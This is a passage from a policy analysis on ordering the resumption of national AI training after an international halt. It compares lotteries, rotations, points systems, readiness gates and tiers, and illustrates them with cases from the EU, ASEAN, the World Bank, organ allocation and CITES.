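Diplomats might prefer to draw balls from a bowl on television, because everyone understands it. The United States held a similar draw on 1 December 1969 to decide the order in which it would call up young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 capsules, one for each possible birthday, into a box, mixed them and poured them into a large glass jar. The earlier a man's birthday was drawn, the sooner the army would call him up.

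The officials had put the capsules in month by month and had not mixed them enough. In a fair draw, the dates in each month should average about position 183. January's average was 201 and December's was 122. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which covered 26 of the 31 days in December instead of the expected 16 or 17. The statistician Stephen Fienberg analysed the draw in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971) and found that a pattern this strong was very unlikely to arise by chance.

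This did not require cheating, and television viewers had no way to see it, but the result stood. For the next lottery, in July 1970, officials used two drums, one for dates and one for numbers, and loaded both in an order that statisticians had randomised. In a draw with only four or 11 balls, nobody could detect poor mixing from the result, because any sequence looks plausible. A government that drew a late place could therefore claim the draw was unfair, and the organisers could not prove otherwise.

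States could keep the ceremony and still avoid this problem by drawing a numbered ball in public and adding its number to the hidden numbers they had already committed to. A government that suspected the draw was rigged could then rely on its own number to keep the result random.

### A lottery weighted by population

A weighted lottery combines the two rules by giving each party a chance in proportion to its population. This fits Broome's idea that fairness follows the strength of claims, if one thinks that a state's claim grows with its population. The parties could issue one ticket per million inhabitants, or 3,667 in all for the four parties above. They would divide the sum of the hidden numbers by 3,667 and use the remainder to identify the winning ticket. They would then remove the winner's tickets and draw again for the next place.

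| Party | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 40% | 35% | 19% | 6% |
| China | 38% | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| European Union | 12% | 17% | 33% | 37% |
| United States | 9% | 13% | 27% | 50% |

In a lottery with tickets in proportion to population, the United States would have a one in five chance of going before China. A strict ranking of these four parties by population would always put it after China. Its average wait would be about 13 months in the weighted lottery, compared with 18 in the strict ranking and nine in an equal lottery. Tickets in proportion to the square root of population would raise its chance of going before China to one in three. Washington would probably reject even that, since an equal lottery would give it a one in two chance.

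Weighting the lottery by population does remove one argument about who counts as a party. Finke assumes that 33 states would sign. If each had one ticket, the EU's members would hold 23, and there would be a 70 percent chance that one of them went first. If the EU entered as one party, it would be one of 11 and have a 9 percent chance. With weighting, the members' combined chance is the same whether they enter together or separately, so the choice does not affect any other party's chance of going first.

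## Negotiated rotation

In a negotiated rotation, the states agree on a cycle of turns, so a state that goes late in one round can go early in the next. A population ranking or a draw produces a single queue, in which a state at the back can only wait. Rotation doesn't require anyone to measure safety or capability, but it depends on every state believing that the cycle will continue.

The order has to change from round to round, because if A, B and C always train in the order ABC, C is always last. Three rounds in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each state in each position once. With one turn every six months, this takes four and a half years. A full rotation of 11 parties would take 121 turns, or about 60 years, so the method only suits a small number of parties or tiers.

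Rotation works best when there are many rounds of similar value, because a state that goes last in one round loses little if it can go early in another. When states resume training, the advantage from the first head start might compound, making the first round worth more than the rest, or the agreement might collapse before the second round. But a later round could be worth more than the first if, for example, the parties raise the limit on training tenfold after each round.

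### The EU Council presidency

National ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws in the Council of the EU, and the country that chairs most of their meetings changes every six months. The chair has no executive powers, but it sets the agenda, steers negotiations and drafts compromise texts (Euronews, 2023). A turn is therefore useful, but a country can do without one for years. Hungary held its first turn in early 2011 and its second in late 2024.

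The European Council (2009), which consists mainly of national leaders, assigned the presidency to groups of three countries for 18 months at a time, under Article 16(9) of the Treaty on European Union and Article 236(b) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The groups rotate equally, but their makeup must also reflect the European Council's criteria of diversity and geographical balance. Germany, for example, shared a group with Portugal and Slovenia. The ministers then set the order. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009* (2009) also allows the members of a group to agree on a different arrangement among themselves.

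Britain was due to preside over the Council of the EU in the second half of 2017, but it gave up the turn after voting to leave the EU. In July 2016 the Council's ministers moved the countries next in line up by six months, according to Agence Europe's *Order of rotating Presidencies revised* (2016). Estonia had to start in July 2017 instead of January 2018, which left it 11 months to prepare. The ministers also added Croatia, which had joined the EU in 2013, and gave it the first half of 2020. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/1316* (2016) sets the order until the end of 2030 and requires the ministers to decide the next order at least a year before it begins.

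This was easy because Britain gave up its turn voluntarily and nobody else had to wait longer. If every later state could resume training sooner whenever an earlier one dropped out, later states would have an incentive to find fault with those ahead of them. Leaving the vacated turn empty would remove that incentive. A reasonable compromise would be to move later states up only when a state gives up its turn voluntarily, and with enough notice to get their data centres ready.

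Hungary did not want to give up its turn at the EU presidency. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 442 to 144, with 33 abstentions, to question its fitness for the role, according to DW's *MEPs say Hungary may be unfit for EU presidency* (2023). In *Breaches of the Rule of law and fundamental rights in Hungary* (2023), Parliament asked how Hungary could "credibly fulfil this task" while failing to comply with EU law and values, called on the Council to find a solution, and warned that it could take measures of its own. But the resolution was not binding, and Hungary took its turn on schedule.

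The two sides disagreed about whether a state's right to its turn depends on its conduct. Parliament's resolution treats respect for the EU's values as a condition for enjoying any right under the treaties. Hungary Today reports that Mateusz Morawiecki, then Poland's prime minister, said taking the presidency away would openly violate the treaties. The equal rotation requirement supports him because it contains no exception for bad conduct.

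The EU's other institutions could still make the turn less valuable. After Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, visited Moscow in the first week of the presidency, the European Commission sent civil servants instead of commissioners to informal meetings in Hungary. A halt agreement could similarly reduce the training allowance of a state that misbehaved. But a smaller run by a careless developer may still be dangerous, so the agreement should also specify, before any turns are assigned, which failures would make a state lose its turn.

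### The ASEAN chair

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a simpler rule. Under Article 31 of its charter, the chair rotates each year in alphabetical order of members' English names, as ASEAN explains. New members are easy to fit in. Timor-Leste, which joined in 2025, will take its first turn in 2029, according to the Daily Tribune's *Singapore unveils ‘Deeper Integration, Wider Partnerships’ as ASEAN 2027 theme* (2026).

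Myanmar has missed its turn to chair ASEAN twice. Before its 2006 turn, the United States and the EU demanded that its military rulers give up the chair unless they moved towards democracy and released the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, according to AP's *Myanmar gives up 2006 Asean chair; RP to take over* (2005). Myanmar gave it up, officially to concentrate on national reconciliation. The other foreign ministers agreed that it could take the chair once it was ready, according to an ASEAN statement (2005).

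Singapore's foreign minister, George Yeo, said ASEAN had left the choice to Myanmar because taking the chair away from any member would set "a very bad precedent". He also conceded that pressure from fellow members might have contributed to the decision (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo's Media Conference On Myanmar's Chairmanship*, 2005). Myanmar eventually chaired ASEAN in 2014.

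By 2023 ASEAN was willing to set that precedent. Myanmar's army had seized power in 2021, and the other leaders saw too little progress on their peace plan for the civil war that followed. They gave Myanmar's 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines and ruled that the alphabetical order would then continue "until a different decision is made" (ASEAN, 2023). Reuters' *Conflict-riven Myanmar cedes upcoming ASEAN chair to Philippines* (2023) says Myanmar ceded its turn, while The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN bars Myanmar from 2026 chairmanship* (2023) calls the decision a ban. Myanmar complained that ASEAN had consulted it but ignored its views, according to CSEAS's *Myanmar after the 43rd ASEAN Summit*.

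The 2005 statement let Myanmar come back when it was ready, but the 2023 decision contains no date or test for its return. If the 11 members keep to the alphabet, its next turn will come in 2036. In an order of resumption, the other states could not plan around one that can return whenever it likes, but a state that does not know whether it can return would have little reason to stay in the agreement. It would be better to publish what the state has to correct and let it take the first free turn after a fixed notice period. The state would also need somewhere to appeal.

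Since the coup, ASEAN has also barred Myanmar's leaders from its summits. In November 2026 the other leaders offered to restore its representation in stages if it made progress on the peace plan. Myanmar's president, Min Aung Hlaing, replied that his government was reconsidering its relationship with ASEAN and that no other member had faced such pressure, according to *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026). A state that was skipped in a rotation could make a similar threat, although his complaint was about representation rather than the chair, so it does not prove that losing a turn drives a state away. A halt might collapse if a state with a large stock of chips left, whereas ASEAN could survive without Myanmar.

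### Taking turns between two rivals

The United States and China might rotate between themselves. The obvious sequence for two states is ABAB, but it favours A in every round. Suppose earlier runs bring a greater advantage, so the four turns are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A gets 4 + 2 = 6 points, and B gets 3 + 1 = 4.

Balanced alternation (ABBA) reverses the order in the second round. A now gets 4 and 1 points and B gets 3 and 2, so each has 5. Players serve in this order in a tennis tie-break for the same reason.

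| Value of the four turns | ABAB | ABBA |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | A 6, B 4 | A 5, B 5 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | A 12, B 4 | A 11, B 5 |

ABBA produces an exact tie only if the first and last turns together are worth as much as the two in the middle. If the four turns are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 points, A wins by 11 to 5. No arrangement of the later turns can make up for a first turn that is worth more than all of them combined. In this example, even if B took all three remaining turns, it would have only 6 points against A's 10.

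The parties could give B more turns. If each extra turn were worth one point, B would need four more to match A, for a total of seven in a row. With six-month gaps, A would wait four years between its first and second turns. A would already have had the turn it cared about most, so it would be strongly tempted to leave the agreement instead of waiting. B would know this from the start and might refuse to go second.

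Tossing a coin to decide who is A would give both states an equal chance, but one would still get 11 points and the other 5. Reducing the value of the first turn is more promising. If a smaller allowance cut that value from 10 points to 4, ABBA would again give each state 5 points. Nobody can calculate that allowance precisely, because the advantage from a run does not rise in proportion to its FLOP, and part of the advantage may come from being first. The parties could still start with a low limit and raise it once both states have had a turn.

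ABBA also has a practical drawback. B has two turns in a row, and A waits 18 months between its turns. Inspectors would therefore have to clear B's first run before its second began, even though no other state would take over between them.

### Swaps and payments

Two states can both gain by trading places in the order if they value those places differently. Indonesia was due to chair ASEAN in 2013, when it also had to chair the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC. It asked Brunei to trade turns so that it could chair ASEAN in 2011 instead, and Brunei agreed, according to Termsak Chalermpalanupap. Myanmar likewise traded its 2016 turn for Laos's 2014 turn because it wanted to present its new elected government to the world.

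All ten members approved the exchange between Indonesia and Brunei, on the understanding that it would happen only once and would not affect Cambodia's turn in 2012, according to *ASEAN Chairmanship*, a fact sheet from Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI). Cambodia had little to lose because it kept its year, but a state waiting to resume AI training could lose a great deal even if its own date stayed the same. If the United States exchanged fifth place for Brazil's first, China, in third place, would have its main rival a year ahead of it instead of a year behind. Such a swap should therefore require the other parties' consent, although any of them could then demand concessions in return.

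Money could also compensate a state for a later place. Suppose going first instead of second is worth $10 billion to state A and $6 billion to state B. If A goes first and pays B $4 billion, A gains $6 billion and B gains $4 billion. A coin toss would be worth an average of $5 billion to A and $3 billion to B, so both would prefer the trade, as they would with any payment between $3 billion and $5 billion. But each government would have a reason to misstate what first place was worth to it, and one that thought its military security depended on going first might not accept a later place at any price.

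Washington and Beijing would probably find it easier to trade in kind, and three kinds of payment seem plausible:

- **Chips.** The state that waits receives chips it could not otherwise buy. It benefits at once, and the supplier cannot easily take them back. Until the recipient's turn comes, inspectors could insist on the same slow connections between chips as during the halt.
- **Model access.** The first state lets the others use its new model. This costs little, but the provider can withdraw it, and the recipients might distil the model. Handing over a full copy would prevent the provider from cutting off access, but would make it much harder to stop misuse.
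- **Inspection rights.** The waiting state sends its own inspectors to the first state's data centres. This is the most useful payment if it fears a secret or reckless run. It does nothing to restore a lost lead, and the first state will worry about espionage.

The first state to resume training benefits immediately, so it has less reason to keep its promises to the others once its run is finished. It should therefore hand over any promised chips before training begins, and inspectors should be able to stop the run if it withdraws their access. Promised access to the resulting model is harder to secure because the model does not exist yet, but a neutral body could hold a deposit until it is available.

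### Leverage and smaller states

The United States would have the strongest bargaining position. It controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the EU (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025). It can offer chips and expect to do better than others if the talks fail. China has fewer chips to offer, but a halt without it would achieve little, so it can demand large concessions for accepting a late place.

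If the two powers set the order between themselves, they could easily put every other state last. Under an ABBA order with six-month gaps, no other state would train for two years. Each power might also overlook faults in the other's runs in return for similar treatment, while the rest of the world shared the risk of an accident.

Abecassis and colleagues describe the choice that states without frontier AI already face. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the provider could copy their data, withhold its best models or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, they may fall behind economically and militarily. An order that makes these states wait longer would make both problems worse, even if it gave them cheap access to models in the meantime.

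Smaller states could bargain better as a group. Abecassis and colleagues recommend that mid-sized economies pool their chips, data and researchers to build frontier models together, partly because the models would give these countries something to bargain with. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The G7 group's chips are too few to win an open race, but if they were all in one well-connected cluster, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half. If the allowance were low, a place in the order would therefore be much more useful to such a group than its share of the world's chips suggests.

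The same chips would give the group some leverage before it signed, because together they could exceed the halt's original cap in less than four hours. But they are spread across many companies and sites, so the group would need time to bring enough of them together. The United States could also respond by restricting further chip sales. Smaller states would be safest if they negotiated jointly before the two powers agreed on an order, and insisted on a latest starting date that no later trade could postpone without their consent.

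## Combining the criteria into one order: a worked example

Each criterion favours different states, so negotiators would probably try to combine several. The five states in this example and their figures are invented. A and B are rivals, and A's best models are seven months ahead of B's. Readiness is the percentage of verification tests a state has passed.

| State | Readiness | Disclosed incidents | Months behind the leader | Population (millions) |
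|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 6 | 0 | 340 |
| B | 60% | 2 | 7 | 1,400 |
| C | 95% | 1 | 12 | 70 |
| D | 80% | 3 | 15 | 450 |
| E | 40% | 0 | 24 | 1,450 |

Each criterion on its own produces a different order:

| Criterion | Order |
|---|---|
| Readiness, highest first | C, D, A, B, E |
| Incidents, fewest first | E, C, B, D, A |
| Capability, leader first | A, B, C, D, E |
| Population, largest first | E, B, D, A, C |

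E comes first in two of these orders and last in the other two, so anyone combining them has to decide which pair matters more.

### Adding up points

The simplest method gives a state four points for first place in each order, three for second and so on down to zero for last. With equal weights, B and C tie at 9 points, E has 8, and A and D have 7. The parties could also count one criterion double:

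| State | Equal weights | Readiness double | Incidents double | Capability double | Population double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

E ranks last if readiness counts double and joint first if incidents count double, so whoever sets the weights determines much of the order.

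If each criterion can count once or twice, there are 15 different weightings. C is first or joint first in nine of them, B in eight and E in four. A and D never come first, but they can with more uneven weights. A leads if capability counts four times as much as each of the others. D leads by one point if readiness and population each count four times as much as incidents and capability. Each of the five governments could therefore propose a formula that includes all four criteria and puts its own country first.

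The choice of weights can also change the order in real indices. In *Rank-optimal weighting*, Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016) looked for the weights that would rank each country as high as possible in the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers 11 aspects of well-being. For 19 of the 36 countries, they found weights that put that country first, though many countries ranked highest with several weights set to zero.

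Small changes in the weights can also change the order. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, studied an index that ranks 62 countries by AI capacity on seven criteria. Moving one percentage point of weight between two criteria made Canada and South Korea, in fifth and sixth place, swap positions. When they drew the weights at random many times and combined the results, the United States and China stayed first and second, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) likewise reports that its choice of weights mainly affects countries in the middle. Such shifts matter more in an order of resumption than in a published index, because each place lower means months of further delay.

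A criterion's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence, and *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a way to measure the difference. In the example, readiness and population rank the states in almost opposite orders, so their points nearly cancel, giving A a combined three points, D five and every other state four. Overlapping criteria cause the reverse problem because they count the same strength twice. Campello and colleagues found that research, the most heavily weighted criterion in the AI index, was closely correlated with three of the other six.

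Rank points don't reflect the size of the differences between states. E has 50 million more people than B, a difference of less than 4 percent. If a new census put B ahead, B would lead alone with 10 points and E would drop from third place to joint last. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by their preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, warns that small differences between countries ranked next to each other may be noise.

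The parties could use the actual figures instead of ranks, but they would have to choose a scale. Suppose the worst state on each criterion gets 0 points and the best gets 100. The totals are B 270, C 233, E 200, D 188 and A 174. Readiness is already a percentage, so a negotiator might suggest using it unchanged. The totals then become B 294, E 240, C 228, D 195 and A 190. E now ranks above C, though the four criteria still have equal nominal weight.

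A state's position can also depend on which other states take part. If D, which is at the bottom, withdrew and the other four were ranked again, with three points for first place, they would all tie at 6 points, and B and C would lose their lead over A.

The most serious weakness for resumption is that a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor result on another. Under equal weights, E goes ahead of A and D because of its large population and clean record, although it has failed 60 percent of the verification tests.

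Multiplying the points instead of adding them would penalise such gaps. With five points for first place and one for last, B gets 96, C 60, D 48, A 30 and E 25, so E falls to last. But E's large population would still partly offset its lack of readiness, even though a large population does not make a data centre easier for other governments to inspect.

### Strict priority

The parties could avoid weights by ranking the criteria by importance and using each one only to break ties left by the one before. With readiness first, the order is C, D, A, B, E. No two states have the same readiness, so the other three criteria have no effect.

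Incidents and capability would have some effect on the order if the parties sorted readiness into bands. With bands 20 points wide, C and D share the top band, A and B share the next, and E is alone in a lower one. If incidents break the ties, the order is C, D, B, A, E. If capability breaks them, the order is C, D, A, B, E. The only difference is whether A or B resumes before the other, which is the question these two rivals are least likely to agree on.

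The US national transplant network, OPTN, has used both methods to allocate donated lungs. Until March 2023, it offered them to ordered groups of patients, such as those with the same blood type as the donor within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. It then replaced the groups with a points score, according to OPTN (2024). The Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) lists 25 percent of the available points for expected survival on the waiting list, 25 percent for expected survival after the transplant and 15 percent for biological factors such as blood type. One aim was to remove hard boundaries, which could place a very sick patient just outside the distance limit after a healthier one just inside it.

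That is a good argument for scores when a donor's lungs can go to only one patient at a time, but it is weaker for AI training because several states can resume on the same day.

### A gate at 60 percent

Suppose instead that the parties set a gate at 60 percent readiness and ignore differences above it. A, B, C and D pass. E does not, but its government knows which tests it failed and that it has to gain 20 percentage points.

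E's success would not move any other state back in the order. Under the points system, however, if E raised its readiness from 40 to 65 percent, it would overtake B on that criterion and tie with C for first place overall, and B would fall to third.

The parties still have to choose the gate's level, so a gate does not end the argument over who decides. B would also fail if the level were 65 percent, and both A and B would fail at 75 percent. B exactly meets the current level, so an error of one point could keep it out.

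Lithuania had this experience when it applied to adopt the euro in 2006. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2006 on Lithuania* found that the country met the conditions on public finances, exchange rates and interest rates. But its average inflation over the previous 12 months was 2.7 percent, above the limit of 2.6 percent. The Commission also expected Lithuanian inflation to rise, and it turned the country down. A day later, new figures for April put both the limit and Lithuania's rate at 2.7 percent, according to EUobserver's *Brussels defends Lithuania euro verdict despite new data*. Lithuania did not adopt the euro until 2015.

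The limit had moved because it was set at 1.5 percentage points above the average inflation of the three best-performing countries. A gate for resumption should be a fixed number that the parties publish in advance, so that a state cannot fail because others have improved. A state that narrowly fails also needs a quick second chance. Euro candidates get a new assessment at least every two years, or sooner if they ask, as Lithuania had. Two years would be far too long to wait when states resume only a few months apart.

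If A passed and B fell one point short, A would gain a head start while B corrected the fault. The parties could require both to pass before either started, but B could then hold A back by failing on purpose. To limit this, the parties could let A start after a fixed period, for example six months after passing, whether or not B had passed by then.

### Draws and tiers

The gate leaves four states with no order among them. They could draw lots to resume one at a time, three months apart, so the last would wait nine months. In half of the 24 possible sequences, A and B are next to each other, and one gets a three-month head start over the other. The head start is six months in a third of the sequences and nine months in a sixth. Depending on the draw, A's seven-month lead could grow to 16 months, or B could end up two months ahead.

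Resuming in tiers avoids this gamble. C and D resume first, and A and B resume together three months later, so no state waits longer than three months. A's lead over B stays at seven months if both then progress at their old rates. C moves from 12 months behind A to nine, and D from 15 to 12.

C and D are a sensible first tier because they have the highest readiness. They are also far enough behind that, at their old rates of progress, neither would reach A's pre-halt level within three months. A and B might complain about having to wait after passing the gate, but each would know that its main rival was waiting just as long.

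If three months is too short, the parties could use some of the time they save to lengthen the gap between tiers. With a six-month gap, A and B would wait six months, still less than the nine months the last state waits when states resume one at a time. C would then come within six months of A, and D within nine.

The main drawback is that the two most capable states would train at the same time. Neither could learn from an accident in the other's run, and each might hurry because it knew the other had started. An equal computation allowance would help; without one, the same starting date would still favour the state with more chips. A common stopping point would also help, for example halfway through the permitted computation, where both states would wait until inspectors had cleared both runs.

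Tiers also work less well when rivalries overlap. If D saw B as a threat, then A, B and D would have to resume together, leaving only C in the first tier. If C and D were rivals as well, all four would resume on the same day. Governments could also exaggerate a rivalry to get into an earlier tier or to keep another state out of one. It would be best to pair only states that would otherwise refuse to sign.

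E could join the second tier if it passed the gate in time. If it passed later, it could start after a fixed notice period, since by then no other state would be waiting.

### Comparing the methods

With three-month gaps, the methods would have the following effects on the five states:

| | Points with equal weights | Strict priority for readiness | Gate with two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of manipulation | A small gain on any criterion can change the order | Only readiness is worth manipulating, but a single point can gain a place | A false result helps only a state that would otherwise fail |
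| Clarity to the loser | A and D are two points behind the leaders, for reasons spread over four criteria | E is last because the other four are readier | E has failed particular tests |
| A's seven-month lead over B | Falls to one month or turns into a lead for B of up to five months, depending on how the parties break ties | Grows to ten months | Stays at seven months |

The points method is the easiest to manipulate. If B concealed its two incidents, it would tie with E for first on that criterion. If tied states split the points, B would total 10.5 and C only 8, so B would be alone in first place overall. Under the gate, B would gain nothing from concealing the incidents.

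Separate results are also more useful to a state that does badly. The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Its successor gives separate scores for topics such as taxation and labour, according to the bank's *General Methodology*. A World Bank official quoted in Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings* said that such scores let countries see exactly where they have the most room to improve.

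A gate with tiers is probably the best of the three methods for these five states. Its weakness is that A's six incidents do not affect A's place in the order. The parties could add a safety gate that requires A to show that it has corrected the cause of each incident.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

A cluster of states just above the gate would be a warning sign. If six states scored between 60 and 62 percent and none between 55 and 59, some governments might be manipulating their results, or inspectors might be reluctant to fail a state by a small margin.

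A cluster can also mean that the gate works. EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income. Caselli and Wingender (2018) estimated in *Bunching at 3 Percent* that the rule increased the number of deficits around that level by about 20 percent. More than four-fifths of the increase came from countries that would otherwise have had larger deficits, so most of the movement was in the intended direction. Inspectors could check whether states had really improved by returning unannounced. If states at 61 percent do much worse the second time and states at 80 percent do not, the first results were probably too generous.

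It is more worrying when officials change the method or the data once they know the result. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happened at the World Bank. In October 2017 a manager approved a final report that ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The bank was then negotiating an increase in its capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their ranking. Aides to the bank's president asked staff to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have been 70th. Staff also considered using only the better of two Chinese cities, but this would have helped similar countries too. They eventually changed three data points, which added almost one point to China's score and returned the country to 78th.

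The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. They described Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, as directly involved in the effort. She rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The World Bank discontinued the Doing Business report.

The staff had looked for data that could reasonably be questioned and that they could change with as little effect as possible on other countries' results. One example was a judgement about a Chinese law with no equivalent elsewhere. Readiness tests could contain similar judgements, such as whether a state has given enough access to its military sites. Inspectors should settle these before anyone calculates a total.

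Officials can also lower a country's rank without changing its data, by raising another country's score. In 2019, according to Machen and colleagues, a World Bank director wanted Jordan removed from the top of a list of the most improved countries. Staff checked Jordan's figures and found them correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score until it overtook Jordan. Jordan could have audited its own result and found nothing wrong.

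A state's rank may also move a lot while its conduct hardly changes. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, recalculated Chile's rank with a constant method and found that most of its large swings came from changes in method rather than in Chilean law. The bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, had suggested that politics was behind the swings, but soon withdrew the suggestion. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, audited the figures and found no manipulation. They considered each major change in method sound, but thought that such frequent changes made the rankings less useful. According to a reply on the World Bank's blog, the changes followed an outside review and wide consultation.

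A state can therefore still lose its place because of honest revisions. Sandefur and Wadhwa recommend committing to a method before seeing the data. For resumption, this means setting the tests, the gate and any weights before inspectors know how each state will score.

Sometimes there is a good reason to revisit the weights. A few months after American hospitals began using the new lung score, patients with blood type O were receiving fewer transplants than the designers had predicted, according to *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025). The simulation behind the score had not screened out incompatible blood types, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. OPTN estimated the shortfall at 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team put the total effect at 138, according to Medical Xpress (2024).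 OPTN's board changed the points for blood type in September 2023, and the change took effect five days later.

The network could point to a specific mistake and to patients harmed by it, whereas World Bank staff began with the rank they wanted for China and then looked for data to change. Before the parties reconsider the weights of the criteria in an order of resumption, they should ask for an error that inspectors can reproduce. They should also ask themselves whether they would have corrected that error if it had hurt a different state.

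Unexplained corrections to published figures are another sign. The Center for Global Development noticed that India's score for 2017 was 55.27 in the printed *Doing Business* report but later 56.05 on the website. The difference was less than one point, but the change to China's score was no larger and moved it seven places. An inspectorate should keep every version of its results public and give a reason for each change.

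Some signs would be specific to AI. Developers might disclose far fewer incidents just after the parties announced that incidents would count, which would suggest that they were hiding them. States might pass the gate and then let their chip registers lapse once they began training. Or a government might keep asking to postpone its test, perhaps because it expected to fail, or because it was training in secret and did not need permission.

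## Which body sets the order

Any body that sets the order of resumption will face the kind of pressure that led World Bank staff to adjust China's rank, so it matters who proposes the order, who decides on it, and what happens if they can't agree.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power council | Either power, or a technical body under them | The United States and China, by consensus | The halt continues |
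| Vote of all parties | Any party | A set majority, such as two thirds | The existing rule stays in force |
| Technical secretariat | Its staff | Its staff, using tests the parties have approved | A state waits until it passes |
| Schedule in the treaty | The negotiators | Every state that ratifies | Before signing, there is no treaty; afterwards, the schedule stands |
| Each state for itself | Its own government | Its own government | Each state starts when it likes |

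### Two powers with vetoes

The MIRI draft gives its coalition two bodies, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget. It also appoints and can recall the Director-General, who runs the Technical Body for a four-year term. The Council acts by consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Each member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

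Scher and colleagues do not describe an order of resumption, but their draft agreement contains three ways to create one. First, the Council could amend the agreement, which requires only its own consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. Second, the Council could let the technical body change the training thresholds. Third, the technical body could authorise exceptions to the cap, which the draft allows for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception for a laboratory in one country but not in another would in effect let the first country resume before the second.

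On all three routes, the United States and China can each block any state's place in the order, including the other's. If each would rather continue the halt than go second, the Council cannot put either first. It can only let them resume together or find a trade that makes second place acceptable. A third state such as Brazil needs the consent of both powers and has no vote. The Council chooses which other parties, if any, to invite to its debates.

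The vetoes become more dangerous once the first state has resumed. If China lets the United States go first and the Council must then approve China's turn separately, the United States loses little by vetoing it, because it is already training, and it lengthens its head start. China should therefore insist that the Council approve the whole order in one decision, after which each state's turn begins automatically unless both powers agree to stop it. The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule since 1995, adopting its trade panels' rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The parties would also have to change the draft's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each large run, because otherwise either power's inspectors could still block a state whose turn had come.

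In an emergency, the Director-General can change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If an American training run went wrong, the Director-General could lower the thresholds the same day, but the United States could withhold its approval and resume training a month later. The draft is unclear on whether a member could use its general veto sooner.

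The emergency power could also loosen the limits, since the draft does not restrict it to tightening them. If the Director-General raised the cap in response to a security threat, a state with 10,000 H100s could complete two runs of 10^25 FLOP before the change lapsed. When states resume training in a set order, emergency changes should only be able to lower limits, and they should last until inspectors have reported on the danger.

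Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size, arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve a change. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join. Each new member with a veto would make a resumption order harder to adopt, but would also make a private bargain between the United States and China less likely.

### A new organisation that proposes

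In Finke's plan, by contrast, the new organisation would only propose the conditions for relaxing the halt, and the parties would decide whether to accept them. Finke leaves the decision to the parties because some will take the risks of AI more seriously than others, so conditions set by the organisation alone might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others.

The same organisation could propose an order, although Finke does not suggest this. Getting every party to accept it would be difficult. If each of 33 parties independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a given order, all of them would accept it only 18 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a council of two. The true figure could be higher because governments do not decide independently, but a state in last place is much less than 95 percent likely to accept.

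For this situation, Finke suggests a variation in which the treaty names a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough. That works reasonably well for a condition that raises the cap for everyone, because the states outside the subset benefit too. But if the subset sets the order, it could give its own members the early places. To guard against this, the treaty could require the subset to include some of the states that would wait longest, or fix a maximum wait that the subset could not extend.

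### The vote on ivory

Governments have already voted on which states could be first to resume a banned activity, selling ivory, under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). CITES bans commercial trade in species listed in its Appendix I and allows trade in those listed in Appendix II with export permits. Moving a species from one appendix to the other requires two thirds of the parties voting for or against.

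The parties put all African elephants in Appendix II in 1976 and moved them to Appendix I in 1989, according to *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Wildlife* by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The 1989 meeting also set up a panel of experts to examine states' requests to move their elephants back to Appendix II.

Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe made such a request at the 1997 conference in Harare. In a secret ballot, 75 states voted in favour, 41 voted against and seven abstained, the Mail & Guardian reported. That was three votes short of two thirds. The request would have passed if three opponents had changed sides or all seven abstainers had voted in favour. Two days later the conference approved a compromise that limited the sale to stockpiled ivory and a single buyer, Japan, the newspaper reported. The British government told Parliament that it and other EU members had helped to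 postpone any trade by at least 21 months, until experts had confirmed stronger controls (Hansard, 1997).

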